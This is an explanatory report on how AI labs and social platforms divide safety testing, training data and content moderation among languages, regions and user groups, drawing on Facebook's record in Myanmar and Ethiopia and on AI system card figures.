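# How AI Labs Divide Safety Data and Red-Teaming Among Languages, Regions and User Groups

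## What is divided, among whom, and why it is scarce

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, put some of their resources into keeping the models from giving dangerous or cruel answers. This work takes skilled people, computing power and time, all of which are in short supply. One model may serve people in hundreds of languages, so the company decides, on purpose or by default, how much protection each language, country and kind of user gets.

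Suppose a team has 300 hours of red-teaming left before a release. In red-teaming, people or automated testers deliberately probe a model for harmful behaviour so that the company can fix it. The team has to split its hours among English, Hindi and Amharic, an Ethiopian language that *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (2020) ranks as the second most spoken Semitic language after Arabic. An equal split gives each language 100 hours. If the team instead follows traffic, and 90% of conversations in the three languages are in English, 9% in Hindi and 1% in Amharic, then English gets 270 hours, Hindi 27 and Amharic three. With three hours, a single tester covering twelve kinds of harm has fifteen minutes for each and no colleague to check the results. The figures in this example are invented, because labs publish which languages they cover but almost never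 how many hours they spend on each.

Dividing hours by market size, counted in users or revenue, favours the second split, because most of the people the model could harm write in English. Dividing them by severity (how grave a harm is, how many people it reaches and how hard it is to undo) could move hours to Amharic if a failure there might contribute to violence while most English failures are minor. The equity argument is that Amharic speakers who use the same product are owed comparable protection, even where an hour spent on Amharic helps fewer people.

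### From policy to monitoring

Companies divide other safety work besides red-teaming. The work starts earlier, with a written policy on what the model should refuse and how it should handle sensitive subjects. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the process at Anthropic. The company's safeguards team drafts the rules by considering the likelihood and scale of misuse, then brings in outside specialists in terrorism, radicalisation, child safety and mental health to stress-test them. Geography already matters at this stage. During the 2024 US election, Anthropic worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, to find out when Claude might give voters outdated information, then added a banner pointing them to better sources. An election in another country would need its own partner and banner.

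A model first learns from a large body of text, then goes through post-training, in which the company shapes its behaviour. Safety data enters mainly during post-training. It consists of the examples, preference judgements and graded answers that a company uses to train a model, or the filters around it, to handle harmful or sensitive requests well. An example pairs a request with a good answer for the model to imitate. A preference judgement records which of two answers a person thought better. The company uses many such judgements to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer, then adjusts the main model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Each item of safety data is in a particular language and assumes a user in particular circumstances. Companies can also tailor post-training to a particular group of users. OpenAI's *GPT-6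 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, describes new protections for under-18s that OpenAI added during post-training, with stricter limits on subjects such as eating disorders and romantic roleplay.

Once a version of the model exists, people can test it through red-teaming and safety evaluations. Red-teaming is open-ended and good for finding failures that nobody had thought of. A safety evaluation is a repeatable test that measures how often the model behaves safely or unsafely on a fixed set of prompts or conversations, so a company can use it to compare two versions of a model, or two languages. Red-teaming findings can be used in later evaluations. For example, OpenAI retests new models against weaknesses found in earlier rounds of red-teaming.

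Human and automated red-teaming differ greatly in scale. For GPT-4o, in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers, who came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. They worked in four phases, and only ten people took part in the first, which tested versions still in development. For GPT-5.6, in 2026, OpenAI ran an automatic search for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards across many subjects. The search used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about eighty years, on a single A100 graphics processor.

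Evaluations also cover some languages better than others. OpenAI builds its hardest ones from real user conversations, known as production data, and runs them on the bare model without the outer layers of protection. Using real conversations keeps the tests realistic, but few will be in Amharic unless someone looks for them. Grading can also be weaker in some languages. Anthropic has its own models grade the answers, a role known as LLM judge, with human review as an additional check. The reliability of a judge's grades in Amharic depends on how well it understands the language.

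A classifier is a model that reads the traffic and flags particular kinds of content. Anthropic runs several at once during a conversation, each built to detect one type of policy violation. When a classifier flags something, the company can add instructions that steer the answer, stop the answer in a narrow set of cases, or act against the account. The classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) without using too much computing or blocking too many harmless requests. They also need safety data in every language where the company wants them to work.

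Monitoring and incident response cover the period after release. Anthropic's staff group conversations by topic, look for patterns across accounts and investigate the worst misuse. When they find a problem, they can ask the training teams to update the reward models or change the standing instructions that a deployed model receives. This makes the sequence a loop, and it probably works best for languages that already have plenty of traffic, because staff can see a pattern in a hundred English complaints but may never read a single Amharic one if nobody on the team knows the language.

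A company can therefore include or omit a language at each of these stages, and later fixes do not make up for an early omission. A classifier added after launch may block a bad answer about suicide in Amharic, but it cannot supply the good answer that training should have produced. For this reason, *Translating Safety* (Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues, 2024), a policy paper from the research arm of the AI company Cohere, recommends that developers address multilingual safety throughout training. According to *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026), companies usually extend what a model can do in a language first, and the safety work often comes later and is less thorough, with translated data, fewer raters and less red-teaming.

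### Language, region and kind of person

A user population is any group to which a company can give a share of its safety effort, whether its members share a language, a region, an age, a condition or an identity. Language is the easiest of these to work with because software can usually recognise it from the prompt, while a user's country or age takes more guessing.

Researchers often sort languages by resources. A low-resource language has little digital text and few labelled datasets, however many people speak it. Quechua, for example, is low-resource despite having millions of speakers. But *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), an analysis of 150 research papers, found no agreed meaning for the term. It grouped the definitions under four aspects: social and political conditions, human and digital resources, artifacts such as datasets and software, and the community's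 say in what others build for it. A shortage of labelled data was the most common criterion. One paper it quotes attributes the neglect of Amharic to a lack of well-annotated datasets and computing, and to "fewer or no expert researchers in the area".

The team with 300 hours starts with much less material in one language than in another. *INCLUDE* (2024), a test of language understanding and regional knowledge, rates Hindi's availability "Mid" and has 5,167 questions in Hindi, while it rates Amharic "Low" and has 131. The label is a rough guide, since Czech is rated "High" and has 50 questions.

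Dividing by language also groups together people with different needs. A woman in London who writes to a chatbot in Hindi about a violent husband is grouped by language with users in India. If the testers wrote their Hindi prompts in Delhi, they probably checked that the model gives an Indian helpline and describes Indian law, so an answer that passes their test could be wrong for her. Dividing by region groups her with other Londoners, but their tests are almost all in English, and neither group of testers has tried her case.

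A fifteen-year-old boy in Lagos who writes in English has the opposite problem. If users are grouped only by language, he is among the best protected in the world. But the English tests may contain nothing about frauds common in Nigeria or Nigerian slang for drugs, and they may rely on emergency services that he cannot call. OpenAI applies its teen protections when it knows or predicts that a user is under 18. A company could test English thoroughly and teenagers thoroughly without checking whether such a prediction works on Nigerian English, because that depends on age, region and language together.

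Training data and classifiers have to work in a particular language, so it makes sense to divide them by language. Policy depends more on region, because laws, elections and insults differ from place to place. Peppin and colleagues report that Cohere's researchers paid native speakers of eight languages, including Hindi but not Amharic, to write harmful test prompts and to mark each harm as "global" or, if it was tied to a particular culture or history, "local". Users of different ages need different limits on the same subject, and separate tests of those limits are recent. OpenAI first included dedicated under-18 evaluations in a safety report in August 2026.

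Nobody can test every combination. Fifty languages, thirty countries and five types of user make 7,500 combinations. Many of these have hardly any users, but spending just one hour on each would take 25 times the team's 300 hours. In practice, a company has to choose one or two ways of dividing its users and accept that the resulting groups won't properly cover people like the woman in London.

### What is still scarce when prompts are cheap

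Test prompts used to be scarce, but a model can now write thousands of them in an afternoon and translate them into most written languages. The price of routine labelling has also fallen sharply. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection on TikTok, 530 labels cost $44 from human annotators and $0.57 from OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

The cost of checking safety data has not fallen as much as the cost of producing it. Peppin and colleagues point out that translated prompts can lose their harmful intent or turn into nonsense, and someone who reads the language has to catch these errors. Even heavily automated methods still involve people. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline called CultureGuard in which models generate the safety data, a classifier filters it, and native speakers validate what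 is left. Cohere's general-purpose Aya test suite has prompts written by people in seven languages and machine-translated prompts in 101.

Published wages for this sort of work are low. *LexPilot* (2026), a Chinese test of legal advice, paid students $7 an hour to write 800 consultations, for a total of $560. Two lawyers with master's degrees then spent 15 hours each reviewing them at $15 an hour, so the review cost $450, nearly as much as the writing. *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (2025), a Korean professional-exam benchmark, paid 23 annotators, all graduates, an average of $8.83 an hour, and the whole job cost about $14,000.

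At the lawyers' rate, 100 hours of red-teaming would cost $1,500 in Amharic and $300,000 across 200 languages, a small sum for a company that can spend 700,000 chip-hours on one automated search. These wages come from academic projects in two countries, and a specialist in weapons or child abuse surely charges much more. Management and security would add to the cost. Even so, the large labs could easily afford to pay for the work, and would have more trouble finding people to do it.

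The team needs a tester who speaks Amharic natively, knows a subject such as suicide prevention or extremist recruitment, and can tell a serious failure from a clumsy sentence. Each requirement shrinks the pool. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for companies under the EU's AI Act, suggests that evaluators of the gravest risks have qualifications such as a PhD, a published evaluation method or three years of work in the field. A lab can hire to that standard in English, but there may be only a handful of candidates in the world for Amharic, many of them with other jobs.

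Policy experts are scarce in a similar way, and red-teaming is of limited use without them. Suppose the tester gets the model to repeat a phrase that a dictionary lists as harmless but many Ethiopians would take as an ethnic threat. Someone has to decide whether the answer breaks the rules and record the decision so that the next grader applies it too. Anthropic relies on outside partners for such judgements, including ThroughLine, which works on online crisis support. A partner that knows Addis Ababa as well as ThroughLine knows crisis support would be harder to find.

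Reliable graders are expensive even in English. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people and models interpret the word "they", paid crowdworkers $40.98 per 100 examples. Many of the workers were unreliable, and dropping them meant discarding more than half of the data, which raised the price to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. A project in English can do this because it has many other crowdworkers to draw on, but a team with only four Amharic graders cannot drop two of them. An LLM judge does not solve this problem, because the team must check its Amharic grades against reliable human ones before relying on them.

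Testing time is also scarce. The European code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of the severe risks it covers, but outside testers have often had less. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that miclchen compiled with a language model's help and spot-checked, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 and that the biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5. Some testers told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that they now get days where they used to get weeks, often through a connection shared with other testers that limits how much they can run.

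Those windows are for outside groups, most of which look for dangerous capabilities. Labs do not publish how long their own staff spend on Hindi or Amharic. The Korean benchmark offers a rough comparison. It took 23 people eight business days, including setup, to cover one well-supported language on a task with no harmful content. A team that starts looking for Amharic speakers when the nearly finished model arrives will probably still be looking at launch. In the last weeks, the team can divide only the hours of people it hired months before, and those who don't speak Amharic can't fill the gap.

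## How social platforms divided content moderation among countries

Facebook uses moderators and software to remove some posts and show others to fewer people. By the end of 2019, it was ranking countries to decide how to divide these resources among them. Two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, it was short of Amharic speakers. The ranking is unusually well documented because Frances Haugen, a product manager who left in May 2021, disclosed internal documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and to Congress. News organisations obtained redacted copies and quoted fragments of them. *A whistleblower’s power*, The Philadelphia Inquirer's summary of The Washington Post's reporting, says a Facebook spokesperson, Dani Lever, dismissed some of the findings as based on "selected documents that are mischaracterized and devoid of any context". Claims from the documents therefore deserve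 more trust where Facebook confirmed them.

### Four tiers for elections, and another list for violence

At the end of 2019, the employees responsible for preventing harm on Facebook met to plan for the next year's elections. They sorted the world's countries into four tiers, according to Platformer's *The tier list*, which draws on Haugen's documents.

| Tier | Countries | What they received |
|---|---|---|
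| Zero | Brazil, India, United States | "War rooms" that monitored the network continuously, dashboards for analysing activity, alerts to local election officials |
| One | Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel, Italy | Similar resources, minus some enforcement and some alerts outside the period directly around the election |
| Two | 22 others | No war rooms |
| Three | The rest of the world | Review of election material only if a moderator escalated it |

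The top three tiers held 30 countries. Facebook operated in more than 190, so at least 160 were in the lowest tier, tier three. There, the company relied on moderators to notice problems and pass them up, which could not happen in languages that no moderator read.

Facebook kept a separate ranking of countries by their risk of violence. According to the company's public account, *Our Approach to Maintaining a Safe Online Environment in Countries at Risk* (Sissons and Isaac, 2021), staff reviewed long-term conditions in each country every six months, using more than 60 outside sources such as conflict databases. They then considered how much Facebook's products could affect the country, along with current events such as elections or outbreaks of fighting. Two former employees told Reuters, in an article that TechCentral republished, that the factors were unrest, ethnic violence, existing laws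 and the number of users. Sissons and Isaac give a country more weight if a large share of its people use Facebook, so a small country can rank high, whereas counting users favours India over almost anywhere else.

Facebook did not always have moderation tools for the countries it ranked as highest risk. It put Ethiopia in its top tier for risk of conflict, Mackintosh reported for CNN in *Facebook knew it was being used to incite violence in Ethiopia*. Yet in June 2020 an employee auditing the company's defences in at-risk countries told colleagues of "significant gaps", especially in Myanmar and Ethiopia. The employee's spreadsheet showed that Facebook had no classifiers for hate speech or misinformation in Amharic or Oromo, two of Ethiopia's most widely spoken languages. Platformer found that Myanmar and Pakistan, also among the highest-risk countries, had no misinformation classifiers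 either.

Facebook had trouble placing people as well. By December 2020 it had managed to put language experts into six of ten "tier one" countries and into no tier-two country at all. (The election list had only five countries in tier one, so these tiers probably belong to the list for violence or to a later revision.)

Part of the problem was that Facebook typically needed a year to build hate-speech classifiers and improve enforcement in a country after making it a priority, according to an internal note that Platformer quotes. The note recommended building classifiers for countries with "on-going violence" and relying on rapid response tools where the violence was temporary.

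That rule is sensible if a classifier takes a year to build, since a riot will be over before the classifier is ready. But it requires staff to predict which violence will last. At the time of the June 2020 audit, Ethiopia had serious ethnic tension but no civil war. War began in the northern region of Tigray that November. A team that started building classifiers for Amharic and Oromo in June 2020 would have finished around June 2021, seven months into the war. A team that waited to see whether the fighting would last would have finished even later.

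The rapid response tools also depended partly on earlier work. During periods of unrest in India, Myanmar and Ethiopia, Facebook showed posts that probably broke its rules to fewer people while staff investigated. Sissons and Isaac explain that a post with a 50% predicted chance of being hate speech could lose more of its audience than one with a 25% chance. Those predictions require a system built to read the language of the posts. Other emergency measures don't depend on language. For example, Facebook let people in Afghanistan lock their profiles after the Taliban took over.

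Facebook employees and a company spokesperson gave conflicting accounts of its Hindi and Bengali classifiers. In an internal case study of an Indian nationalist organisation, employees wrote that because of "our lack of Hindi and Bengali classifiers" the company never flagged or acted on much of the group's anti-Muslim content. The spokesperson, Mavis Jones, told Reuters that Facebook had added hate-speech classifiers for Hindi in 2018 and Bengali in 2020, and separate ones for violence and incitement in 2021. The case study is undated, although a person familiar with the documents placed it in 2021. Both accounts could be right if the early classifiers missed the kind of post that the employees were studying, which a list of supported languages would not show.

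Money also limited human review. Platformer describes an internal note from May 2019 in which Facebook set out plans to make hate speech harder for users to report, and to close reports automatically if few people had seen the post or the problem was not severe. The note's author argued that reviewers found no violation in 75% of hate-speech reports and could spend their time better by searching for worse posts. The author also wrote that the company was spending more than it had budgeted for outside reviewers and would have to reduce capacity. Closing reports unread saves the most time when most reports are wrong, but in a country with poor automatic detection, users' reports may be the only way a dangerous post reaches a reviewer.

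Sissons, then Facebook's director of human rights policy, defended the tiers to Platformer as good practice under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should weigh the scale and severity of a harm and whether they can remedy it. She also pointed out that the UN works in six official languages, while Facebook had native speakers reviewing posts in more than 70. This is a good defence of having tiers, but it does less to explain why a country in the top tier for violence had no classifier in its main languages. Facebook told Reuters that it decided where to deploy AI by market size as well as by a country's risks, which is another part of the explanation.

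### What the 87% figure measured

The best-known figure from the documents is that Facebook devoted 87% of its work against misinformation to the United States. Reports differ on whether the 87% refers to money, effort or time.

The clearest figures on how a platform divided moderation among countries are for staff hours at Facebook. In 2020, its employees and contractors spent more than 3.2 million hours finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content, of which 2.8 million hours (about 87%) went on content posted in the US, according to Business Insider's *Facebook spent the equivalent of 319 years labeling or removing false and* (2021), citing The Wall Street Journal. At 2,000 hours a year per full-time worker, that equals 1,400 people for the US and 200 for all other countries. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Digital Directions* (2021), citing The Atlantic, also describes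 the remaining 13% as staff hours.

The New York Times (2021) calls the 87% a share of the "global budget for time spent on classifying misinformation", which probably means the hours spent or planned. Later accounts shortened the phrase. For instance, Rochefort and Rogoff write in *Cross-checking Facebook* that Facebook allocated 87% of its "budget for combating misinformation" to the US. That wording sounds like dollars and seems to include software.

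The Washington Post found the 84% figure in a 2020 summary of the company's "efforts against misinformation". The other 16% went to the "Rest of World", a category that included India, France and Italy. Neither the Post nor the other outlets explain why the two figures differ. The figures may cover different months or tasks.

The gap per user is very large in either version. The Times reports that North Americans made up 10% of daily users. If 10% of users get 87% of the hours and the other 90% get 13%, each user in the first group gets about 60 times as many hours as each user in the second. With 84%, the ratio is about 47. Both ratios are slight underestimates for the United States, because the 10% also includes Canadians.

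Facebook did not deny the figure, but a spokesman, Andy Stone, told the Times that it was incomplete because it left out the company's outside fact-checking partners, most of them based abroad. Facebook told CNN that it had more than 80 such partners, 70 of them outside the US. AFP, in a story carried by Mizzima, quoted Nick Clegg, then a vice president, as saying that people had raised "legitimate questions" about fragile countries and that "we need to do more".

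Stone's point is fair, but the partners may not have changed the ratio much. In Ethiopia, the two partner organisations had six fact-checkers between them. More importantly, all these numbers concern misinformation. Nobody has published a comparable split of Facebook's work on hate speech or incitement, which matter more in a country close to war.

### Myanmar

In 2014, Facebook had one content reviewer who spoke Burmese, a contractor in Dublin. By 2015 it had about four for 7.3 million active users, according to Reuters' August 2018 investigation *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*. An outsourced team in Manila also handled posts from Myanmar at first, but its members worked in English. One of them recalled that when they came across possible hate speech in Burmese, they answered that they didn't know the language.

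Reuters also reported that the number of users had grown to 18 million by 2018. Facebook had more than 60 "Myanmar language experts" by that June, according to NDTV. By November it had 99 native-speaking reviewers, according to *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018), which the company published that month. Facebook had therefore gone from one reviewer for every 1.8 million users to one for about every 180,000. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace compares the two Burmese speakers of early 2015 with the 18 million users of 2018, which overstates an early shortage that was already severe.

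Software could not easily replace the missing moderators. Most computers store text in Unicode, a standard that gives every character its own number. Many people in Myanmar used an older system called Zawgyi, so the same Burmese slur could reach Facebook's filters as two different strings of numbers. Warofka writes that this made automatic detection harder and left even less support for the country's other languages.

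The hiring came after the worst of the violence. In 2017, Myanmar's military carried out a campaign of killings and expulsions against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (2018) holds the security forces, and above all the military, principally responsible for the abuses. In a passage quoted by Silicon Republic, the mission called Facebook's response "slow and ineffective" and asked for an independent examination of how far posts on the platform had led to real violence.

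Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018), a legal commentary, notes that the mission also relied on a statement posted on Facebook to support its findings that the military leadership had planned the operations and acted with genocidal intent. Such a post is good evidence about the person who wrote it, but much weaker evidence of what readers went on to do. Later, another UN body, the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, studied 43 Facebook pages and 10,000 posts from the second half of 2017 and concluded that coordinated hate campaigns were part of a strategy to dehumanise the Rohingya before and during the attacks.

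Facebook commissioned and paid for its own assessment from BSR, a non-profit that advises companies on human rights. BSR kept editorial control, and its staff interviewed 60 people in Myanmar between May and September 2018. Facebook agreed with the conclusion, which it summarised as "we weren't doing enough" before 2018. News outlets took this as an admission of guilt, but Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) disagreed and called the assessment "anodyne".

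The evidence that Facebook neglected Myanmar is very strong, since the company concedes it and the staffing numbers are public. There is also good evidence that people close to the military used the platform to spread hatred. But nobody has shown how many more attacks Facebook would have prevented with forty reviewers instead of four, and it is hard to see how anyone could. The army had guns and its own chain of command, and would have had other ways to spread propaganda.

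Facebook measured its recovery in Myanmar by its "proactive rate", the share of the hate speech it acted on that it had found before any user reported it. Facebook reported that this rate rose from 13% in late 2017 to 63% in the third quarter of 2018, when it acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech. The rate is easy to misread because it leaves out the hate speech Facebook missed. If users publish 1,000 hateful posts and the company removes 40, having found 38 of those itself, its proactive rate is 95% even though 960 of the posts are still online. Something similar was happening worldwide. Rochefort and Rogoff compare the company's public figure of 95% with an internal estimate that it acted on as little as 3–5% of hate speech. In Afghanistan, an internal study put the share it acted on at 0.23%, according to Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III*.

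### Ethiopia

Critics had warned that Ethiopia could repeat what happened in Myanmar. After the killing of the Oromo musician Hachalu Hundessa in 2020, Berhan Taye, then a policy manager at the digital rights group Access Now, watched livestreamed lynchings on Facebook and saw posts that called for the extermination of ethnic groups. She and other volunteers collected such posts in spreadsheets and sent them to Facebook. Taye told CNN that Facebook left many of the posts up and sometimes asked the volunteers to translate them.

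Even the help Facebook provided could be in the wrong language. The news agency AFP employed one fact-checker in Ethiopia, Amanuel Neguede, who worked with a Facebook tool that collects suspicious posts. Until May 2021, the tool gave AFP only English posts from Ethiopia, and few of those. Once it included Amharic, Neguede saw drastically more claims each day. Before then, a count of flagged posts would have understated the amount of suspicious content in Ethiopia.

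In March 2021, an internal Facebook team reported that an Amhara militia was using the platform to "seed calls for violence", recruit and raise funds. The team warned in bold type that "current mitigation strategies are not enough". Facebook told CNN that over two years it had added staff with local expertise and review capacity in Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya. It would not say how many people reviewed Ethiopian content.

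Mackintosh notes that it is difficult to tell when an atrocity results directly from something online. The best chance of tracing such a link is in a single case, like the one Amnesty International investigated in its 2023 report *A Death Sentence for My Father*. In late 2021, Facebook users published posts that identified and threatened Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, and gunmen killed him outside the family home weeks later. Amnesty concluded that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had contributed to abuses against Tigrayans by failing to remove such posts and by promoting them through its ranking system.

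The professor's son, Abrham Meareg, had reported the posts before the killing. In December 2022 he, an Amnesty researcher and a Kenyan legal organisation sued Meta in Kenya, where contractors moderated content for the region. They want the court to order a compensation fund, changes to the ranking system and more moderators. In April 2025 the High Court in Nairobi ruled that it had jurisdiction to hear the case, but it did not decide whether the posts caused the killing. If the case goes to a full trial, a judge may have to decide whether a company can be liable for spending too little on moderation in a language, and Meta may have to disclose staffing numbers that it has refused to give journalists.

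### Arabic and Hebrew

Facebook mostly removed too little content in Myanmar and Ethiopia, but it removed too much Arabic content. Arabic was the third most common language on the platform, so a lack of users is unlikely to explain the poor moderation.

One internal Facebook report, quoted by the Associated Press in MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), found that moderators flagged inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content "77 percent of the time". This probably means that 77% of the posts they flagged as terrorist were harmless, since flagging 77% of all harmless posts would have removed most Arabic posts from the site. Facebook also found that nearly half of the Arabic removals that users appealed were wrong. In May 2021, during a war in Gaza, Instagram briefly banned a hashtag for the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem because the company had confused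 the mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites, with a terrorist group.

Part of the problem was that "Arabic" is too broad a category, with some thirty dialects. Most of the moderators were Moroccan, and according to an internal document, there were few or no reviewers from Yemen, Libya and the Gulf states. The company nominally covered Arabic, but a Moroccan moderator may not understand a post from Yemen. This is somewhat like having a tester in Delhi check answers for a Hindi speaker in London.

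BSR studied the same weeks of May 2021 in a second review, which Meta published in September 2022. It found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and that Meta's systems had proactively detected potentially violating posts at much higher rates in Arabic than in Hebrew. At the time, Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. It had also sent some Arabic posts to reviewers who did not know the dialect. BSR concluded that the bias was unintentional, but that Meta's actions had harmed Palestinians' freedom of expression.

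The review shows that one population can get too much enforcement and too little at the same time. Meta deleted Palestinians' harmless posts because its Arabic classifier was poor, and missed Hebrew threats against them because it had no Hebrew classifier. Arabic speakers therefore needed a good Hebrew classifier as well as an Arabic one, and the Arabic one could make things worse for them if nobody measured its mistakes by dialect.

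### Moderators by language, and what changed in 2025

The EU's Digital Services Act now requires the largest platforms to report how many people moderate content in each official EU language, the kind of figure Facebook withheld in Ethiopia. In its first count, published in late 2023, X (formerly Twitter) listed 2,294 moderators for English, 81 for German, 52 for French, two for Italian and one for Polish.

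Dividing by the number of users in each language would be best, but national populations allow a rough comparison. Germany has about 84 million people, so X had roughly one German-speaking moderator per million residents. France had one French speaker per 1.3 million, Italy had one Italian speaker per 29 million or so, and Poland had one Polish speaker for all 37 million. These are rich countries, and Polish is not an obscure language. The English figure isn't comparable because those moderators also review posts from the United States, India and everywhere else people write in English.

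A headcount is also a poor measure of moderation work because it does not show how many hours each person spends on a language or how much the software catches first. Platforms may also count differently. In its report for April to September 2024, Meta (2024) notes that it could not always separate Facebook's figures from those of its other services. Dividing such a combined figure by Facebook's users alone would overstate the number of moderators per user.

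The law's biggest gap is that it covers only the EU's official languages. Maltese speakers can find out how many moderators read their language, which has about half a million speakers, but the Act does not give the same right to people who write in Amharic, Burmese, Arabic or Hebrew. Each of those languages has many more speakers and is spoken in places where there has been recent violence.

Since the start of 2025, platforms have cut back on some of this work. Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with Community Notes, a system in which users write corrections and rate one another's. It kept professional fact-checkers in the rest of the world for the time being. Under Meta's policy page, *Our approach to misinformation*, the company may show a post to fewer people if a fact-checker rates it false, but only "outside the United States".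 The United States, which once got 87% of the hours, has therefore lost a protection that other countries still have. X already relied on Community Notes, and in July 2025 it began a trial in which AI systems could write them. In August 2025, TikTok put hundreds of moderation jobs in London at risk as it moved work to other offices and to automated systems.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in January 2025 that automated enforcement would concentrate on illegal content and the most severe violations. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) reports that Facebook's worldwide removals for violence and incitement later fell from 11.5 million in the second half of 2024 to 1.4 million in the second half of 2025, and removals for hateful conduct fell from 12.2 million to 2.5 million. Some of the removals avoided would have been mistakes,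 which the change was meant to prevent. Meta publishes these totals for the whole world, so they do not show whether removals fell as much in Myanmar as in Denmark.

Between August 2025 and July 2026, researchers at Human Rights Myanmar collected 232 Facebook posts that they judged to be hate speech serious enough to restrict under international law. More than half targeted the Rohingya. The researchers watched each post for a month without intervening, and 132 disappeared. They then reported the remaining 100 through ordinary accounts inside Myanmar, and Facebook removed three. After the researchers appealed every rejection, Facebook removed 13 more. The other 84 stayed online.

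The researchers could not tell whether Facebook or the users themselves had deleted the first 132 posts, and they had not drawn a random sample. They also had no comparable test from before 2025, so the study cannot show that the new policy made Myanmar less safe. Its evidence on user reports is more direct. Facebook rejected most of the reports exactly 96 or 120 hours after the researchers sent them, and most of the appeals after exactly 156 hours. Human Rights Myanmar suspects that the system may reject whatever is still in the queue at a deadline, though batch processing could produce the same pattern. If Human Rights Myanmar is right, the practice resembles the 2019 plan to close minor reports automatically, but many of these posts were about a group that had already survived mass killings.

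### How far a chatbot resembles a platform

AI companies face several of the problems that Facebook had, including a shortage of people who know both a language and a subject. As with Facebook, the number of languages a company supports doesn't show how much quality varies among them. Researchers have also proposed coverage tiers for AI models. The Ethiopian timetable is perhaps the most useful warning, because Facebook had identified the right country but was still a year away from protecting it.

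Harm spreads differently through social platforms than through chatbots. A platform carries one person's post to thousands of others, and its ranking system may favour the post because it makes people angry. Crisis Group, which studies armed conflict, argues that making Facebook's ranking less dependent on engagement would leave harmful posts in place but make them less visible. Facebook made this change in some countries, including Myanmar and Ethiopia. A chatbot usually answers one person and has no feed ranking to change. Its dangerous advice about suicide can harm a teenager without anyone sharing it, though propaganda it writes still needs a platform or a messaging app to reach many people.

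The Myanmar case should worry AI labs mainly as an example of what happens when nobody on the staff can read what the product is showing its users. It is a poor guide to how much violence an undertested chatbot might cause, because the damage there depended on organised groups reaching millions of people.

Facebook's classifiers of 2020 were largely separate tools for each language, so a good English classifier did nothing for Oromo. A chatbot uses one model for all languages, so safety training in English may also change its behaviour in Oromo. A language that gets no safety work of its own may therefore still get some protection, though a lab could overestimate how much. The shared model also makes country-specific measures less useful. Facebook could reduce the reach of risky posts in Ethiopia for a few weeks without doing the same in Kenya. But if a model is easier to misuse in Amharic,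 anyone in the world who can produce Amharic text can exploit the weakness.

Outsiders would also find the problem harder to discover. Taye's volunteers could collect hateful posts in spreadsheets because the posts were public, and the people targeted could see and report them. Conversations with a chatbot are private. A person who gets a bad answer in Amharic may not recognise it as bad, and someone harmed by what another user did with an answer may never learn that a chatbot was involved. To find out how the model behaves in Amharic, an outside group has to test it with its own prompts or rely on what the company chooses to publish.

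## What AI labs test now and how they say they choose

Most of what outsiders know about AI companies' safety testing comes from system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models. Few are as specific about language as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1. (Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards in biology and cybersecurity.) Anthropic runs its main test of harmful requests, which covers 16 policy areas, in English, Mandarin Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, French, Russian and Korean.

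### Seven languages at Anthropic

Anthropic reports a harmless response rate, the share of harmful requests to which the model gives no harmful help. The rate was 94.67% through the API, which outside developers use to build their own products, and 99.53% on claude.ai, where Anthropic gives the model standing instructions about safety. The over-refusal rate, the share of sensitive but acceptable requests that the model declines, was 0% through the API and 0.34% on claude.ai. Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers and monitoring it uses in production, so real users have more protection than the tests measured. Someone who uses Claude through another company's app still depends partly on the instructions that company wrote.

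All four figures pool the seven languages. The API score was almost two points below that of Anthropic's previous release, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic attributes most of the gap to questions about illegal drugs, and smaller parts of it to questions about disordered eating and targeted violence. It doesn't break the gap down by language, so readers cannot tell whether the model gave too much detail about drugs as often in Hindi as in English.

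Earlier in the year, readers could check the results for each language. Anthropic published separate rates by language for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, and in April for Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected partners.

| | English | Arabic | Chinese | French | Korean | Russian | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, harmless responses | 99.11% | 99.87% | 99.64% | 99.72% | 99.72% | 99.61% | 99.78% |
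| Opus 4.6, over-refusal | 0.37% | 1.09% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 0.82% | 0.35% | 1.06% |
| Mythos Preview, harmless responses | 97.64% | 97.90% | 97.53% | 97.78% | 98.01% | 97.97% | 98.06% |
| Mythos Preview, over-refusal | 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.08% | 0.04% | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.06% |

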